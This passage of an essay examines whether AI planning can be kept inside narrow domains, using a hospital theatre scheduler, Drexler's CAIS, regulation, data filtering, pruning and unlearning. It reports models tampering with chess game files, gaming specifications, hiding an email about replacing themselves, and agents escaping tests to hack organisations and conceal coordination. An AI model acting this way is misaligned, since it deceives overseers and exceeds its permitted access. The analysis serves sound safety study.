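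The hospital in *Development and clinical application* drew a boundary of this kind for practical reasons. Staff had spent about seven hours a day on scheduling, and nurses complained that the assignment process wasn't transparent. The new system left out the anaesthetists, who had their own shifts and scheduling software. That made it easier to build, but such a system could produce an excellent schedule for an afternoon when there are too few anaesthetists to carry it out.

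Even the narrower scheduling task may involve decisions that are hard to formalise. *Allocating operating room time in orthopaedic trauma* reports a survey in which 84.6% of surgeons agreed that the severity of the orthopaedic problem mattered most. When they had to choose between realistic cases, only 53.6% agreed on which was most important. *Decision support system for the operating room rescheduling problem* keeps the software's task small by having it support a human manager, who still has to resolve such conflicts.

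Research may be harder to keep within a narrow boundary than scheduling. One commenter on Raemon's dialogue pointed out that nobody can write a complete plan for a series of biological experiments, because each surprising result may change how the experimenters understand the problem. A plan of manageable length has to include an instruction like "do some science and digest the results", and whoever carries that out must be able to reason about whatever turns up. The same commenter thought that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might still cure cancer. If that is right, molecule design could do a lot of good within a narrow boundary; otherwise, the useful system is the one in the bottom row of the table.

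### Building a boundary

Engineers don't have to rely on the boundaries that tasks already have. They can build one, and for the theatre scheduler it might look like this:

- *Fixed inputs.* The scheduler receives a table with one row per patient, giving the length of the operation, the kit it needs and a code for the surgeon. It gets no names, emails or news.
- *Fixed outputs.* It returns a theatre and a starting time for each row, and a separate program rejects anything else.
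- *A formal problem.* The hospital defines a good list with an exact formula, such as the number of patients treated minus a penalty for each hour of overtime.
- *Mechanical checks.* Another program confirms that no surgeon is in two places at once and that every patient has a recovery bed.
- *No other channel.* The scheduler runs on a computer without a network connection and can't send messages or order equipment.

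Another joke from the comments on Raemon's dialogue shows why it helps to limit an AI to a fixed set of outputs. Someone asks an AI for advice on beating a grandmaster, and it replies, "ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went". The grandmaster realises that his opponent knows about his affair, and loses as gracefully as he can. An AI that can only output legal chess moves could not give this advice, even if it knew about the affair.

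It's possible to put a number on how much a narrow output can convey. Choosing one order for sixty operations conveys at most

$$\log_2(60!) \approx 272 \text{ bits}$$

That is enough for a hidden message of about 34 characters. A separate program could leave less room for a message by shuffling anything that doesn't affect the quality of the list, such as which of two identical theatres a patient goes to. A provability oracle that answers yes or no conveys one bit per question.

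Mechanical checks work best in mathematics, where a program could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example. Hospitals have no check as good. A program can confirm that a hospital list breaks none of the written rules, but whether the list was good depends on what happens that day.

One commenter proposed two requirements for using a specialised AI safely on a problem like cancer. The AI's environment must be small enough for people to specify exactly what they want in it, and the AI must be unable to infer that a larger environment exists. A small network trained from scratch on coded tables might meet the second requirement, but a language model can't because its training text describes hospitals. It could easily infer that a code attached only to hip replacements stands for a surgeon.

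### Effects that cross the boundary

But outputs have effects as soon as people act on them. Suppose the scheduler puts the same surgeon last every Friday until she resigns. Each list passes every check, yet the scheduler has caused a surgeon to leave the hospital without sending any messages. In drug discovery, a designed molecule may be a poison, and a model that predicts toxicity in order to avoid toxic molecules could just as well search for them.

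This is a good objection to the idea that a boundary makes a system harmless. But a boundary that stopped all outside effects would also make the system useless, since a theatre list is only useful if people follow it. A more reasonable aim is to prevent the planner from *choosing* its outputs for their effects outside the task.

By that standard, the built boundary works quite well for a small network trained on simulated days. Nothing in the network's inputs or reward reflects whether surgeons resign, so it cannot plan to make one resign, though it may cause a resignation by accident. The same boundary is much weaker around a language model, which has learned that people resign when their employers treat them badly. The model still chooses only 272 bits a day, but a few hundred lists a year give it a fair amount of influence over the people who have to work through them. Whether it uses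 that influence depends on its goals.

Retraining the scheduler on the hospital's own records could also teach it to affect things outside its task, much as trial and error could teach a chess program to take memory from other programs. If nurses exhausted by tiring lists stop recording their overtime, those lists will appear to cause less overtime, and the scheduler will learn to produce more of them.

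The hospital can respond to each problem by adding a rule, such as that no surgeon goes last more than one Friday in four. Each rule deals with an effect somebody has thought of, but in a rich domain people can't be sure they have thought of them all. The rules therefore improve the boundary but never complete it. That is probably good enough for an ordinary scheduler, and hospitals already tolerate the same uncertainty about human schedulers. The uncertainty would be much more worrying with a system far better than people at finding gaps in the rules.

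### Models that changed the game

In early 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and three colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI, tested what language models do in a chess game they can affect by means other than legal moves. They told seven models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine that none of them could hope to beat by ordinary play. Morris (2025) notes in *Sore loser* that the models entered their moves through a general command line, so they could also reach the files that ran the game. The models had a scratchpad for writing out their reasoning.

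The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model, and Time reported the results. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

The other five models, including o1 and o3-mini, which were newer than o1-preview, didn't try unless the researchers gave them a hint. Klein's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never tampering to doing so more than two-thirds of the time when the prompt described Stockfish as exceptionally strong and immune to confusion.

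The exact rates don't mean very much. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers, called them approximate because companies change their models without announcing it. The rate for o1-preview was higher in early tests and later fell, and heavy demand for R1 during the study shortened its thinking time.

Two larger studies from May 2026 suggest that the behaviour isn't limited to chess or to those models. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in 21 text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer, and recorded automatically whether a model used them. Twelve models used them at an average rate of 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Harder puzzles generally raised the rate. The rarest shortcut, at 3.8%, was inserting text into what the opponent would read, the nearest equivalent to bribing or distracting the other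 player. Some of the other figures may be a little inflated, because a model that only opened the hidden answer was counted as using it.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in situations closer to ordinary office work. Some models recorded invalid sales to reach a quota. In another test, a model sorted a user's emails, one of which recommended replacing the model with a better email assistant. The researchers measured how much more often models hid this email than a similar one about replacing the user's Slack assistant. All the leading models they tested exploited their instructions at least sometimes in most of the eight settings.

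They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The trained versions exploited their instructions 32% to 170% more often. Across the pairs, the increase averaged 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the other tasks.

### Broad planning or a badly enclosed task?

The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to calling the chess results cheating. He argued that the models solved their task with the moves available to them, which included rewriting the board. López, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, adds that the models would have a real alignment problem if researchers had told them to follow the rules and they had still broken them. Roth and colleagues ran something close to that test in three puzzle games. Explicitly forbidding shortcuts lowered the rate of shortcuts in all five models, but not to zero.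 So unclear instructions explain part of the behaviour, probably a large part.

Bergstrom is right that the chess task was poorly bounded. The instructions described logical chess, but the task was real-world chess played through a command line. Even noughts and crosses allows more than legal moves when played this way. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), models that were losing the game altered the program or the opponent, or left the game.

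But bad enclosure can't be the whole explanation, as one can see by imagining different players in the same set-up:

| Player | Can submit only legal moves | Has a command line |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on chess | Plays chess | Still plays chess, because it has no concept of a file |
| Language model | Plays chess, usually worse | Sometimes alters the game |

To tamper, a planner needs both an opportunity and enough knowledge to use it. The chess study is therefore good evidence that a language model's planning doesn't stay within the domain of its task. The model found a way to win at chess by tampering with computer files, which is the kind of cross-domain plan that domain confinement is supposed to prevent.

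It is much weaker evidence of broad planning skill, because the chain was short and ran through software, which these models know extremely well. Some of it may also have been habit, since a model rewarded in training for getting programs to report success might go to the file that records the result without working out many consequences. The much larger increase that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found in coding tasks fits this explanation. The hidden emails are harder to explain as a coding habit, because hiding them selectively seems to involve some idea of what the user might do after reading them.

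In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). Anthropic's models were doing security exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. In July the company considered its models' break-ins closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models. It withdrew that judgement in September after finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and pursued the exercise recklessly. It found no sign that they had any goal beyond the exercise, and it believes that proper isolation would have prevented every incident.

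Its finding that isolation would have worked supports those who want to build boundaries. But the models were pursuing a small, assigned goal, and this did nothing to limit their methods once the boundary had a gap.

Much therefore depends on how the theatre scheduler delivers its list. It could send a table to a program that rejects everything except theatres and times. Or it could log into the hospital's records system with an instruction to change only the timetable. That access would be more convenient and would let it correct mistakes in the records. Roth and colleagues' results suggest that the instruction would help but that a capable model might occasionally ignore it, most likely on days when it couldn't honestly fit everyone in.

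## Can broad capability be assembled from bounded services?

A hospital could divide the work among many limited AI systems instead of giving one capable agent access to everything. One system might forecast how long operations will take, another put them in order, and a third check the schedule for clashes. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that AI as a whole could develop this way, an idea he called *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS).

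LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that performs a task within limits on its output, resources and time. The services would eventually be comprehensive because one of them develops new ones. For example, if no service could schedule endoscopies, the development service would build one that could. The collection would then be as capable as AGI (artificial general intelligence, a single system that can do nearly everything people can), although each service would do only its own task.

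Drexler also separates learning from performing tasks. A developer can train a system, freeze it and copy it to a thousand hospitals. A separate process then pools the hospitals' experience, trains a new version and tests it before release. This would partly solve the problem of a frozen scheduler getting worse as its hospital changes.

### A translator with unlimited knowledge

Drexler's main example of a safe service is translation, a job that ends once the translated text is delivered. A translator benefits from knowing history, psychology and the subject of the text, so a superhuman one might know nearly everything. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described the translator as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, and said he didn't consider it an agent.

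This differs from keeping a planner's world model small, because the translator may know all about ward managers and budget committees but uses this knowledge only to choose words.

The translation example does show that a system can have broad knowledge and a bounded task. It shows less about planning, because a translator doesn't have to choose words for their effects on the world, whereas an operating theatre schedule is only good if it has the right effects. The description of a translator as a function from one string to another is also too broad, because it fits a language model asked how to make a rival clinic's surgeons resign.

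### Why efficiency should remove irrelevant thinking

People often assume that optimising an AI system harder makes it more dangerous. Drexler argues that the opposite holds for bounded tasks. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record. Suppose developers train a system to maximise

$$Q - \lambda C$$

where $Q$ is the quality of its results, $C$ is the computing it uses, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of computing. Any thinking that doesn't improve the results lowers the total, so training should remove it. Developers can also set $\lambda$ well above the real cost of computing to make this pressure stronger. Drexler concludes that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He requires the goal to be bounded in space, time and scope, and wants the developers to penalise side effects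 too.

Suppose the theatre scheduler earns one point per patient treated and loses points for every hour of recorded overtime. It also loses 0.05 points for each line of thought.

| Line of thought | Gain | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| How late each surgeon usually runs | 0.80 | +0.75 |
| How to win over next year's budget committee | 0 | −0.05 |
| How to discourage nurses from recording overtime | 0.30 | +0.25 |

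Training for efficiency removes thinking that doesn't help with the task, so it would remove the thoughts about the committee. It would keep the thoughts about discouraging the nurses, which are harmful but help with the task. A penalty for side effects could prevent that harm if somebody foresees the problem. Drexler hopes that AI models trained to predict human approval and disapproval would help with this.

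Pressure for efficiency also does little to remove abilities that take no extra resources to keep. A typical language model uses about the same amount of computing per token on any subject, so a penalty on computing may shorten its answers without reducing what it knows. Limiting the network's size should work better, because a small network has less room for irrelevant skills. But efficiency can also favour generality, since training one large model for a thousand tasks may be cheaper than training a thousand small ones.

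### Design and advice

Engineering design is a harder case for Drexler than translation, because a good designer has to understand the world, make plans and talk to people. He divides the work as follows:

1. One service talks to the client and describes what they want.
2. Another turns the description into a technical specification, including constraints that the client took for granted.
3. A third generates designs, simulates them, scores them and tries again.
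4. Other services screen and compare the results before anyone builds them.

The third service is a planner by any definition, but it plans only inside a simulator, and its goal is to produce a design that scores well there. Drexler doesn't see human oversight as an obstacle, because finding out what people want is part of designing something for them. This arrangement has the same weakness as the similar boundary around the theatre scheduler, which is that a design can have unforeseen effects once somebody builds it.

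Another danger is that an adviser may manipulate people into following its advice. Suppose a hospital now treats 45 patients a day, and an AI adviser can recommend one of two new timetables, A or B. The manager dislikes A but finds B flattering.

| Plan | Patients treated if followed | Chance that the manager agrees | Expected patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 50% | 50.0 |
| B | 52 | 95% | 51.7 |

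An adviser optimised for results recommends plan B, or exaggerates the benefits of plan A until the manager agrees to it. Drexler would instead optimise the adviser for the result *if the manager follows the advice*. It would then compare plan A's 55 with plan B's 52 and recommend plan A, and it would gain nothing by making the manager more likely to agree.

This solution may be hard to apply. Drexler concedes that competition could favour systems that tell people what they like to hear. Developers who train an adviser on users' ratings may also unintentionally reward persuasion.

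Drexler uses the same approach for biomedical research. Critics had imagined that a superintelligent agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler doubts that anyone would train a single system on "cure cancer". Different systems would model cells, develop techniques, run experiments and compare funding proposals, and people would oversee any experiments on living subjects, as the law often already requires. But a person or an AI system would still have to decide what to do after a surprising result.

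### Do hard tasks split cleanly?

Richard Ngo, who discussed the proposal with Drexler over several months, argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He uses writing the essay as an example of a task that doesn't split cleanly. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote about them.

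Drexler answers in his report that a unified agent must do all the same subtasks, so combining them in one system only hides them. Companies already achieve more than any individual by dividing work among specialists. Neural networks can divide work too. In a 2017 translation system, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, which developed specialities during training.

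Ngo, however, doesn't deny that a powerful AI could have parts. He objects to requiring parts that people can specify or understand, because systems trained as a whole tend to beat systems whose structure people design. If any useful part counted as a service, he points out, so would each lobe of the human brain. The translation system supports Ngo better than it supports Drexler, because Drexler himself calls the experts' specialities "peculiar", and it would be hard to check whether such a component was doing only its job.

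Ngo adds that people use largely the same faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, combining the services in one system is more efficient. Language models have since shown that such combined systems can work very well.

### The coordinator

Even if every service is safe, a coordinator has to combine them. Ngo expects the coordinator to need a broad understanding of the world and training episodes long enough for complicated plans to play out. A coordinator with goals of its own could use all the services to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services too, in which case the two would disagree mainly about how competitive such a coordinator could be.

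Drexler suggests that much of the coordination could be done by look-up. A network would represent every task and every service as a point in a high-dimensional space, and send each task to the nearest service. "Schedule endoscopies" would presumably be close to a service for scheduling operating theatres. Online shops already match customers to products this way. But this method only finds a service for a task that somebody has already defined. It doesn't choose the subgoals, which may be the hardest part of planning.

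Dividing knowledge among services also doesn't confine the whole system. In the earlier example, a scheduler needed to free a recovery bed. If one service had information only about early discharges and another only about porters, neither could find the 25-minute plan, which combines the two. A coordinator that collected facts from both and ran A* would find it.

Drexler proposes monitoring which services a system uses. A system that organises food production has good reason to use services that prepare and deliver food, but a request for one that makes neurotoxins should set off an alarm. This could catch flagrant misuse, but would probably miss the early discharge, which uses only ordinary hospital services.

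The coordinator's skill may also transfer more easily than any other component's. *Training the Orchestrator* describes one example, a system that assigned planning problems to helper agents and apparently left the search to a separate program. A hospital's coordinator could use such a program too.

### Why users hand over control

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI tools, which only give people information or advice, will tend to lose out to agents that act for themselves. One reason is that a tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive. The other is that agents can become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own experiments, training examples and calculations can learn more than one that has to use what it is given.

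For example, suppose a manager spends half an hour every morning checking the theatre scheduler's list and changes it once in a hundred days. Letting the scheduler publish its lists directly would save 50 hours of the manager's time for each list the manager would have changed. Most hospitals would find this tempting, and it might go well for years.

Ngo expects the same pressure at the top of companies. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy serves no purpose, and the system that replaces them might get an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

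In his report, Drexler is more optimistic about senior decision-makers. He accepts that people will hand over decisions that depend on speed, as in missile defence and financial trading. But he argues that strategic decisions leave time to think, and that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. He also expects powerful people to want to keep their power.

Humans may keep authority over decisions in name only. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* imagines a chief executive or military commander whose AI gives good advice so consistently that they do little more than click "yes, go ahead". Drexler's argument also barely covers the many decisions that junior staff make to a deadline, which fall between split-second tactics and grand strategy.

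In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. He allows that such a system could still be specialised, and thinks this would make it easier to control because it would have fewer ways to gain power. But he also sees incentives to build more general systems. His view implies that specialising a system can be worthwhile even if it still makes plans.

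### Services in 2026

Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He has since acknowledged that a single general technology, the language model, translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. He had also argued that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services, and he now thinks language models weaken this argument considerably, though not decisively. General agents turned out to be easier to reach than he had thought.

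Drexler still considers his framework a good description of AI development, because people give general models particular roles. His retrospective *Framework for a Hypercapable World* says that systems with many components have become dominant. It compares a safe arrangement of such components to a large institution. In this arrangement, several models propose competing plans, others criticise the plans, people choose between them, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks. No single component has to be trustworthy, because its rivals and critics gain nothing by hiding its faults.

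Assigning a model a role limits only what people ask and allow it to do. A language model working as an "operating-theatre scheduling service" can still plan how to empty a rival clinic, so its planning ability isn't confined. Specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold are closer to the bounded services Drexler originally had in mind. But if a general model decides when to use AlphaFold and what to do with the results, the general model does the planning.

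Teams of agents can also misbehave together. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Drexler could fairly reply that his design depends on critics with opposing jobs, whereas these agents shared a goal. The incident still shows that dividing a bounded task among many agents doesn't make it safe.

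### Two properties out of three

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) makes a less demanding proposal than requiring every system to be narrow. He wants to avoid systems that combine high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (working across many domains) and high intelligence (doing cognitive tasks well). He would accept any two of these together, so the theatre scheduler could be superhuman and run unsupervised if it handled only theatres, or superhuman and general if people kept control of its actions.

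To enforce this, Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computing used to train and run AI, partly built into the chips. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while developers of more limited systems would get legal protection.

The general scheduler is less safe than the narrow one, although both are permitted. It can already plan for other outcomes, and someone could make it autonomous by connecting it to a program that carries out its suggestions. Aguirre notes that language models can become agents. Broadening the narrow scheduler would take more work, assuming it had learned only scheduling. Limiting generality is therefore a more reliable way to confine planning than limiting autonomy.

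Generality is also hard to define. Aguirre lists chess programs and AlphaFold as examples of narrow AI, but MuZero as an example of general-purpose AI alongside GPT-4 and Claude, even though each trained copy of MuZero plays only one game.

### How laws define generality

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The law imposes stricter duties on the most capable of these models, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Aguirre cites an estimate of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4, released in 2023. But the amount of computation used in training doesn't show whether a model plans.

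Other parts of the Act depend on how people use a system. An AI that assigns work according to employees' behaviour or personal traits counts as high-risk even if it can do nothing else. An operating-theatre scheduler that learned which surgeons tend to run late and gave them worse slots might qualify. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task from the high-risk category, so narrowness can reduce a developer's obligations.

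In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill that would ban superintelligent AI. It has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A statement from Sanders' office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* (2026), also mentions systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

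| System | EU AI Act | US bill, by its sponsors' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained only on theatre tables | Not a general-purpose model, but its use may be high-risk | Probably outside the ban |
| Scheduler built on a leading language model | Uses a general-purpose model | The underlying model is plausibly inside the ban |

Because of this definition's wording about easy modification, a developer couldn't escape the ban by training a general model to refuse everything except scheduling if a little more training would undo the refusals. The second definition covers planning directly, but to apply it, regulators would have to find out what a system is capable of planning, which is much harder than counting arithmetic operations.

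Neither of the EU's approaches fits Drexler's original proposal very well. The Act defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one based on a general-purpose model. A coordinator that combined a thousand narrow models might be able to do almost anything, yet fall outside that definition because none of its models was general.

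## Can a network be made skilled in one domain only?

Giving a general model a narrow role leaves its other abilities in place, so a hospital that wants a scheduler with no skill outside operating theatres needs a different kind of network. Its engineers could train a small network on theatre data alone, train a large one on broad data that leaves out chosen subjects such as finance, or remove the abilities the scheduler doesn't need from a general model.

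### Training on one domain alone

Narrow training already works for some valuable tasks. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, a weather model that outperformed traditional forecasting systems. Both only make predictions, so they don't show that engineers can train a strong planner this way. The paper also repeats the argument that specialized models make better use of limited capacity, but this assumes that skills from different domains don't help one another.

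*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial task in which each input is a string of 68 zeros and ones. The first four digits act as switches, and each switch has its own set of four digits among the other 64. When only one switch is on, the network must determine whether that switch's set contains an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 digits combined. The network isn't told which digits matter and has to learn this.

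The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four easy problems and the hard one, and 27 learned the hard problem within two billion examples. They trained another 40 on the hard problem alone, and none learned it.

On the hard problem, a network that has found 15 of the 16 digits still does no better than guessing, so partial progress gives it almost nothing to build on. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, compared with only 635,376 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks solved the four easy problems in their first layer, then combined the results in the second. Consistent with this, networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, even when they had about as many internal numbers in total. But mixed training helped these networks too, so the explanation is incomplete.

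This may partly explain why general models do so well at many specialised tasks. However, the breadth that helped here was very limited, because the easy problems were components of the hard one. A theatre scheduler might need practice at freeing one recovery bed before it could manage a whole day, but it wouldn't need to train on novels. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on the broad text that language models use. Narrow training looks less promising when a component skill lies outside the domain. For example, a system that runs drug trials has to predict what volunteers will do, and trial records alone may not teach it that.

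### Leaving subjects out of broad data

A developer who needs broad training can still try to keep particular subjects out of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology, as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the total.

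The filtered models scored at chance on one set of questions about the biology left out of their training data, and their other abilities showed no clear loss. The researchers then tried to teach them the subject with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering still limited what the models learned more than any of the alternatives did. Several hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after training.

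O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. They think finding good training text may be harder, since the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering whole documents throws away harmless text and can still miss stray phrases. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, trying to make models ignorant of medicine but not of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the matching unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both methods worked better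 on larger models, which is encouraging, although all of these models were tiny compared with the leading ones.

Filtering has a serious weakness in any system that can look things up. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models answered the biology questions well. A scheduler trained without text on hospital finance might likewise use financial information once someone gave it the accounts.

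### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the earlier analysis of when training produces search, has proposed a *STEM AI* trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, with nothing about people. Its developers would also inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. Without a detailed model of human behaviour, it should be much worse at deceiving people, though it could still be an excellent planner.

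A STEM AI would be of little use for running a company, negotiating a contract or recruiting patients for drug trials. Hubinger thinks its technical work alone might bring huge benefits, including cures for major illnesses. But it couldn't help researchers align other AI systems with human intentions, because that requires thinking about humans. A STEM AI might speed up the development of powerful AI without making it any safer.

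Hubinger doesn't think keeping the system ignorant of people would be enough to make it safe. He expects that a STEM AI optimised to the extreme would still have reasons to act against human interests. Even a system that never considered anything outside its subjects might design another AI that did.

Training data would be another difficulty. O'Brien's filter removed about one document in twelve, but a STEM AI's training data would have to exclude nearly everything people have written. Even a physics paper reveals something about its authors and what they hoped to prove. The strongest mathematical results of 2026 came from models trained on text about almost every subject, and a system limited to abstract problems might be much weaker. An engineer could also supply some of the missing knowledge by adding a description of the people involved to the prompt.

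### Cutting a general network down

Starting from a general model avoids these training problems, but the network then already has the unwanted skills. *Pruning* means deleting parts of a trained network, such as individual neurons. It would be an easy way to narrow a model if theatre skills occupied one set of neurons and finance skills another.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two families of the odd-or-even problems. They measured how much deleting each neuron affected the hard problem in the first family, then removed as many of the least important neurons as they could while still being able to restore the first skill with a little retraining. Often they could restore part of the second skill too, because some neurons served both. How much the two skills overlapped depended on the network's random starting values.

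They got better results by first training the network on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty called the *group lasso*:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains the weights $\theta_i$ of one neuron, which are the strengths of its connections. Suppose two neurons each have the weights 3 and 4. Each contributes 5, so the penalty is 10. If one neuron held all four weights, the penalty would be about 7.1. Training therefore tends to concentrate a skill in a few neurons and switch off the rest. After this training, the researchers couldn't recover the second skill at any level of pruning.

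They also compared pruning with training a small network from scratch and with *distillation*, which trains a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. For recognising handwritten even digits, pruning reached 97% accuracy with less data and fewer neurons than the other two methods. For predicting Python code, pruning and retraining a billion-parameter Llama language model was also more efficient, though the researchers describe this result as tentative.

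Neither comparison tested skills outside the chosen task, so the pruned networks, though smaller, may have kept their other skills. With Python, after enough retraining, deleting random parts of the network worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important. The network apparently had no separate set of Python neurons to keep.

Language models built as a *mixture of experts* may be easier to cut. Like the 2017 translation system that Drexler cites, they send each token to only a few of their many small "expert" networks. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) removed half the experts from a Qwen model, keeping those most useful for programming. Jha measured the damage partly by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step.

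| Experts kept | First programming test | Second programming test | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.0% | 77.2% | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Half | 89.6% | 72.8% | 5.5 | 12.0 |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 65.9% | 5.5 | 30.9 |

The model with half its experts was nearly as good at programming but much worse at predicting ordinary conversation. Choosing the experts at random instead ruined its programming, so its skills were more separable than those in Michaud's Llama model. But the selection method that worked best on Qwen did badly on a Gemma model. Higher perplexity on chat also doesn't show that the lost skills would be hard to relearn.

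Developers can build this separation in from the start. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) made all the tokens in a document share one limited pool of experts during training. Groups of experts then specialised in subjects such as mathematics, without anyone labelling the documents. Keeping only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject lowered accuracy in that subject by about one percentage point, compared with ten points in a standard model. This is good evidence that a small part of a network can do well in one domain on its own, but confinement also requires that this part can't do much in other domains.

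### How quickly removed abilities return

*Unlearning* leaves a network at full size but trains it to forget a subject. RMU, one of the best-known methods, pushes the model's internal representation of that subject towards a random pattern and is designed to preserve its other representations. The model then answers questions on the subject badly, but much of the knowledge may remain.

*Gradient routing* prepares for removal during the original training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the purpose as giving a network a structure that puts a chosen ability in a known place. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that works as follows:

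1. Reserve some of the network's components for the subject to be removed, such as biology.
2. When a training example is clearly about biology, let it change only the reserved components.
3. When an example is clearly about something else, switch the reserved components off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. Train normally on examples that are hard to classify.
5. After training, set the reserved components to zero.

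Gradient routing works better than filtering when some labels are wrong. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole network learns biology from it, but with gradient routing the network tends to store even unlabelled biology in the reserved components. The method slowed general learning by about 6%.

Shilov and colleagues tested it on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained several versions on biology and counted how many tokens each needed to match a model that had kept its knowledge of biology.

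| How the model lost biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million |

Rathi and Radford found a similar gap for medicine. In their largest models, undoing the most thorough form of token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and RMU's disadvantage grew with model size.

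Unlearned knowledge can return even when nobody tries to restore it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on harmless sentences about different people could revive forgotten answers if the sentences had the same form. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that unrelated training tended to move a network's weights back toward their values before unlearning. According to *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), unlearning may block a shared route to many facts but leave the facts in place. Relearning a few of them could then reopen the route to the others. If a hospital retrained a scheduling model on this year's timetables, it might accidentally restore what the developers had removed through unlearning.

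Distillation can make unlearning more durable. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers made a model unlearn a skill and then trained a second network to imitate that model. When retrained on the skill, the second network learned it much more slowly than the first, probably because it had copied the first model's behaviour but not the traces of the skill that remained inside it. O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments only covered models of up to 500 million parameters and up to 500 steps of retraining.

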